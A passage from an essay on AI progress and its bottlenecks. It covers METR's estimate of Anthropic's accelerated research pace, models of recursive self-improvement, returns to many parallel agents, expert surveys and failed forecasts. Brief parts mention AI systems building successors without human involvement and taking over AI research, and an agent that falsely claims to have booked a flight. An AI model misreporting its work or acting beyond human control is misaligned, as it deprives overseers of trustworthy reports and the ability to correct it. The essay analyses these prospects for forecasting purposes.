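| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
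| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years' worth of progress in one. Bot Mutiny reports at least two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's original, mainly covers tasks that are easy to check.

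METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also guesses that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet do much research on its own.

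Zvi quotes METR as seeing no evidence that algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. This counts against scarce chips being about to stop progress, at least at this company. But METR adds that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and that it is not confident in its current view. Twelve months is also short compared with the time it takes to build power stations.

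Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to hold back the evidence, and contrasts this with the figures OpenAI publishes.

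METR could at least disagree with Anthropic in public. It said that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What a doubled pace says about the bottleneck

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Still, a bottleneck would produce a large gap like the one between 12 and 2.

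With equal weights, fixed computing power and σ = 0.5, a 12-fold increase in labour raises output by a factor of 1.85, close to the measured 1.9. If these assumptions hold, Anthropic has almost reached the upper bound of 2, and even unlimited AI labour would add only another 8%. But if the staff exaggerated and AI really increased research labour fourfold, output rises by a factor of 2 when σ = 1. That also fits the measurement, and in this case further increases in labour would keep speeding up research.

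Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so neither calculation describes the company exactly, but they show why researchers cannot tell from one measurement of the pace how close the limit is. Researchers would need to see how the pace changes when AI labour grows much faster than computing power, or when a company gives some teams more chips and others more AI assistance.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is usually easier than moving ahead of them.

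This seems to contradict METR, but the two accounts can overlap. METR rules out faster growth in training compute, which is only one input. Companies also buy chips for experiments, hire researchers, and pay for data, practice environments and running AI agents. An economist may count spending on those agents as an input, while METR counts their work as AI's contribution. The difference matters because a speed-up that depends on spending will fade when the budget stops growing, whereas one that comes from better AI could continue.

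### When AI improves the systems that do the research

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems may speed it up further. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. A common way to model the question is

growth rate of A = k × L^λ / A^β

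where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. The growth rate then changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

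Suppose improvements become twice as hard to find each time efficiency doubles (β = 1), and the first doubling takes a year. If twice as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before. If they make progress 2.6 times as fast, each doubling takes 23% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 52 months. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

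Computing power for experiments could be that limit. The simple model has a constant λ, but if σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, each doubling of labour raises output by a smaller percentage than the last. At σ = 0.5, the first doubling raises output by a third, while going from 16 to 32 times the original labour raises it by 3%. The feedback would then weaken even if it started strong.

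The figure of 2.6 comes from a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, as described by Naam in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. This figure is an assumption of their model, not a measurement. Naam tentatively calculates that the present feedback is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

### Many agents at once

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working together. Naam mainly argues in his post that running more AI agents in parallel mostly makes work faster, and does much less to help AI solve harder problems.

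He compares several ways output can depend on the number of agents. If output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Returns can also be logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output, or they can be even weaker. He says the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse.

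Logarithmic returns could arise from the way problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a test has ten problems that an agent solves on one attempt in 10, ten that it solves on one in 100, ten on one in 1,000, and so on. Ten times as many independent agents would then solve roughly ten more problems. Adding agents does not help with problems that they have no chance of solving. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, and Li and colleagues found that models often fail to do so.

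Using more agents to work faster also has limits. If 5% of a project consists of steps that must be done one after another, no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

Naam also uses figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This corresponds to a power of about 0.1, near the bottom of his scale. However, the number of experiments also depends on how many chips the company sets aside for them. The agents may have had plenty of good ideas that went untested for lack of chips, so the low figure doesn't show that extra agents are of little use. It also doesn't measure how good the experiments were.

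Naam's opponents can point to mathematics, where OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Naam replies that we know how many agents ran but not what each contributed. A fair test would give the same problem to 100 agents, then 1,000, and compare the results. The success shows that a large group of agents can do something remarkable, but without such a test we can't tell whether the group needed to be so large.

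Noah Smith, who runs the blog, is not sure how much Naam's argument matters while the underlying models keep improving. This is a good reply, because Naam's evidence concerns copies of today's models. Each system in Amodei's country is better than a Nobel Prize winner, and more capable agents might be much better at dividing up work and judging each other's ideas. Naam says that he wishes there were more data and that the returns may change. His charts also extend the curves from about 100 agents to a billion, much further than the extrapolations that Mlodozeniec and Frei found so uncertain.

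### How long a bottleneck can delay one task

For a single task, the question is how long a shortage of computing power would delay AI surpassing people. The task might, for example, need a model with 1,000 times the effective computing power of today's best, counting both more computation and more efficient methods.

| Situation | Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
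|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 4 | 2.5 | 3 years |
| Training runs grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 years |
| Power stops growing, chips still improve | 1.28 | 2.5 | 6 years |
| Power stops growing, and research slows too | 1.28 | 1.5 | 11 years |
| Neither improves | 1 | 1 | never |

If computing power stopped growing but research kept its pace, the delay would only double. A shortage of computing power could therefore easily make a prediction for 2030 wrong. The task would stay out of reach for ever only if chips and methods both stopped improving too soon, or if their improvements kept getting smaller and never added up to a factor of 1,000. Current measurements show no sign of improvements shrinking in this way, though they cover only a few years.

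The required factor is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody knows how much more computing power a model would need to write a great novel or run a company well. For some tasks, computing power is not the main obstacle. Drug development, for example, may be limited mainly by trials on patients, and more chips can replace only some of those trials. But human researchers need the trials as much as AI does, so AI could surpass human researchers by learning a little more from each trial.

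## Expert opinion and the record of past predictions

Nobody can measure how much data or computing power a task needs before some system has done it, so forecasts about the hardest tasks rely partly on judgement. AI researchers should be better judges than most people, but they disagree, and earlier experts predicted advances both far too early and far too late.

### What researchers said in surveys

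Sceptics often quote a survey of 475 people in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of participants worked in academia and 53% were in North America.

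Respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. Only 36% of them, about 170 people, answered those for the chapter on hype, Brooks's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns that this self-selection may bias the results. Of these, 79% said that the public perception of AI does not match reality. Live Science reports the 79% as a share of all respondents, and the 76% may also come from only part of the sample.

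The question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which Live Science narrowed to language models. Someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea, and expects that idea next year, would also answer "very unlikely", so the answer doesn't imply that any task will stay beyond AI. According to the AAAI report's chapter on robots, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines that act in the physical world at human level or beyond.

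Other surveys asked for dates. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
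| AI Impacts, 2023 | When will there be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people? | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | How likely is it that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | If they do, when will AGI arrive? | 2050 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates in the first two answers are 69 years apart. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the same group's survey the year before. If a change of wording or a year of news can shift the median this much, the exact dates deserve little weight.

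The institute's panel gives the better indication of how many experts expect a permanent limit. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even with this demanding definition, the typical expert gives only a 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI has arrived, and that 20% includes AGI arriving after 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

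### What might replace scaling

The Stanford AI100 study, which asks a panel of experts every five years where AI stands, published its third report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. According to Constantin, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks that new, high-quality data are running short and that computing power for leading models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

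The panel doubts scaling but does not expect progress to stop. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists among the report's main points that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. The panel adds that few people predicted the present state of AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. Stanford HAI's separate AI Index states that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. This finding and the panel's doubts about scaling can both be right, because the index measures what systems can do and the panel is describing which methods will improve them.

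However, longer reasoning and the experiments behind better algorithms also need computing power, so the panel's alternatives do not remove that constraint. But METR found no sign at Anthropic that computing power would significantly limit progress over the next year.

### Where leading researchers stand

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to that goal. He favours systems that learn an internal model of the world from video and other sensory data. He has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, so his objection is to present methods. Those methods keep changing, which makes his objection hard to test.

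Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said a new age of research was beginning. He also expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, which means by 2045 at the latest. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said on the same podcast a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning after training.

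Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the AAAI report, gives a more technical reason. He told Live Science that present systems are large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction. In his view, such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. As evidence, he says ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. Players who have learned the ring strategy can do so, and the weakness survived several attempts to repair it. But Russell's argument applies less well to reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps and feed that output back in.

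Gary Marcus has made the most testable claim of the sceptics. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

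Among the optimists, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AI with all human mental abilities by the end of the decade. He thought this might take one or two more breakthroughs, so he partly agrees with the 76%, but he expects researchers to find what is missing soon. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. That event is fairly well defined, but one outcome can't show whether 60% was the right number.

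Other optimistic statements are much harder to check. Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that systems which "start to point to AGI" are coming into view, and Dario Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". If AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, that won't refute Amodei's statement, because he said only that it could.

### Predictions that failed

The table gives well-known claims about what machines would or would not do.

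| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not by 1985, and still cannot |
| Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher, 1965 | No chess program can play even at amateur level | A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967 |
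| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | A program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | It may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | American hospitals offered a record number of training places in 2025 |
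| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 |

People often quote Dreyfus as saying that a computer would never play good chess. He later insisted that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, and that description was roughly accurate. He was arguing against Simon and Newell, who had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a deadline that had almost passed. Dreyfus was closer to right about the timing, but popular accounts usually mention only his 1967 loss to a chess program.

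Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. The advice was clearly bad, but whether the prediction was right depends on what "better" covers. Programs now match or beat radiologists at finding certain things on certain kinds of scan, but radiologists also deal with unusual cases, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

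LeCun's mistake is relevant to the argument about missing data. He believed no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because everyone knows it already. Either some texts did explain it, or the models worked it out from related descriptions. His defenders can reply that answering a question about a table is much easier than moving one with a robot arm, which AI still does poorly. But he had said that even a far more powerful model would never learn this from text, and one did within about a year.

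### Why such lists mislead

Lists like this one are poor evidence of how good either side's judgement is. No one can confirm a claim that AI will *never* do something, so every such claim with a known outcome has failed, however sensible the people who made it were.

Predictions with deadlines can turn out right or wrong, but people remember the embarrassing failures. They rarely quote the researcher who correctly said in 1966 that there would be no robot housekeepers by 2000. Suppose that in 1990 experts named 100 tasks that AI would not do within thirty years, and were right about 80. A writer who picks ten examples from the other 20 can make it look as though sceptics are always wrong. A sceptic can do the same to optimists by picking from their failed predictions.

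To avoid this, someone has to write the list before the outcomes are known. AI Impacts helped run such a survey in 2016, when 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their median forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about 2022, which was too early. The median was 2026 for writing a good high-school essay, which ChatGPT could do in 2022. It was about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90.

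Although DeepSeek reported the result itself and used a published contest, the forecast date was probably more than twenty years too late. In these examples, the researchers were too optimistic about manual work and too pessimistic about writing and mathematics. These are only three of the survey's 32 milestones, and judging the survey fairly would require scoring all of them.

Some forecasters now also publish how confident they are. *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Lee, 2025) gives each prediction a probability, such as a 75% chance that capital spending by the five largest technology companies would exceed $500 billion. Readers can then check whether about eight in ten of the predictions made with 80% confidence came true, which is fairer than picking out one miss. Most respondents in Brooks's chapter wanted researchers to build a public collection of predictions and check it regularly.

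*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities, is another forecast that can be scored. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team later estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. But AI's contribution to speeding up AI research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of the level predicted for that point. An overall score can therefore hide a much larger miss on the most important part of a forecast.

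### What both camps expect AI to keep getting wrong

In November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world much more gradually. They write in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) that none of them would be "that surprised" if, by the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website or do most other everyday tasks, such as shopping online, filing taxes and arranging meetings.

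They compare the AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book a flight to London by accident. An AI system might do well on average but occasionally fail in a way no person would, for example by getting lost on the website and then claiming to have bought the ticket. They expect AI to be reliable enough where a person can reasonably check the work, but think it may still be unusable in 2029 in settings that need very high assurance.

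The *AI 2027* group thinks these flaws will plausibly be solved within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. The statement, published by the magazine Asterisk, also gives the group's median dates for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can at least as well as the best humans. The dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035, and all three had moved later since April.

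A system that booked flights perfectly in 2028 would refute neither side, because in the statement both said only that a failure would not surprise them. They made a firmer prediction that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement already puts that in doubt, if the proof is correct and mathematics counts as science. Both sides also thought it possible that AI would outscore the best people on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028.

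Narayanan and Kapoor predict that, whatever benchmarks show, people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The prediction gives a time frame, but it will be hard to check because they don't say which jobs. In the longer run, they expect that AI could automate most mental work, much as machines took over most physical work, and that people would still control the systems and decide how to use them.
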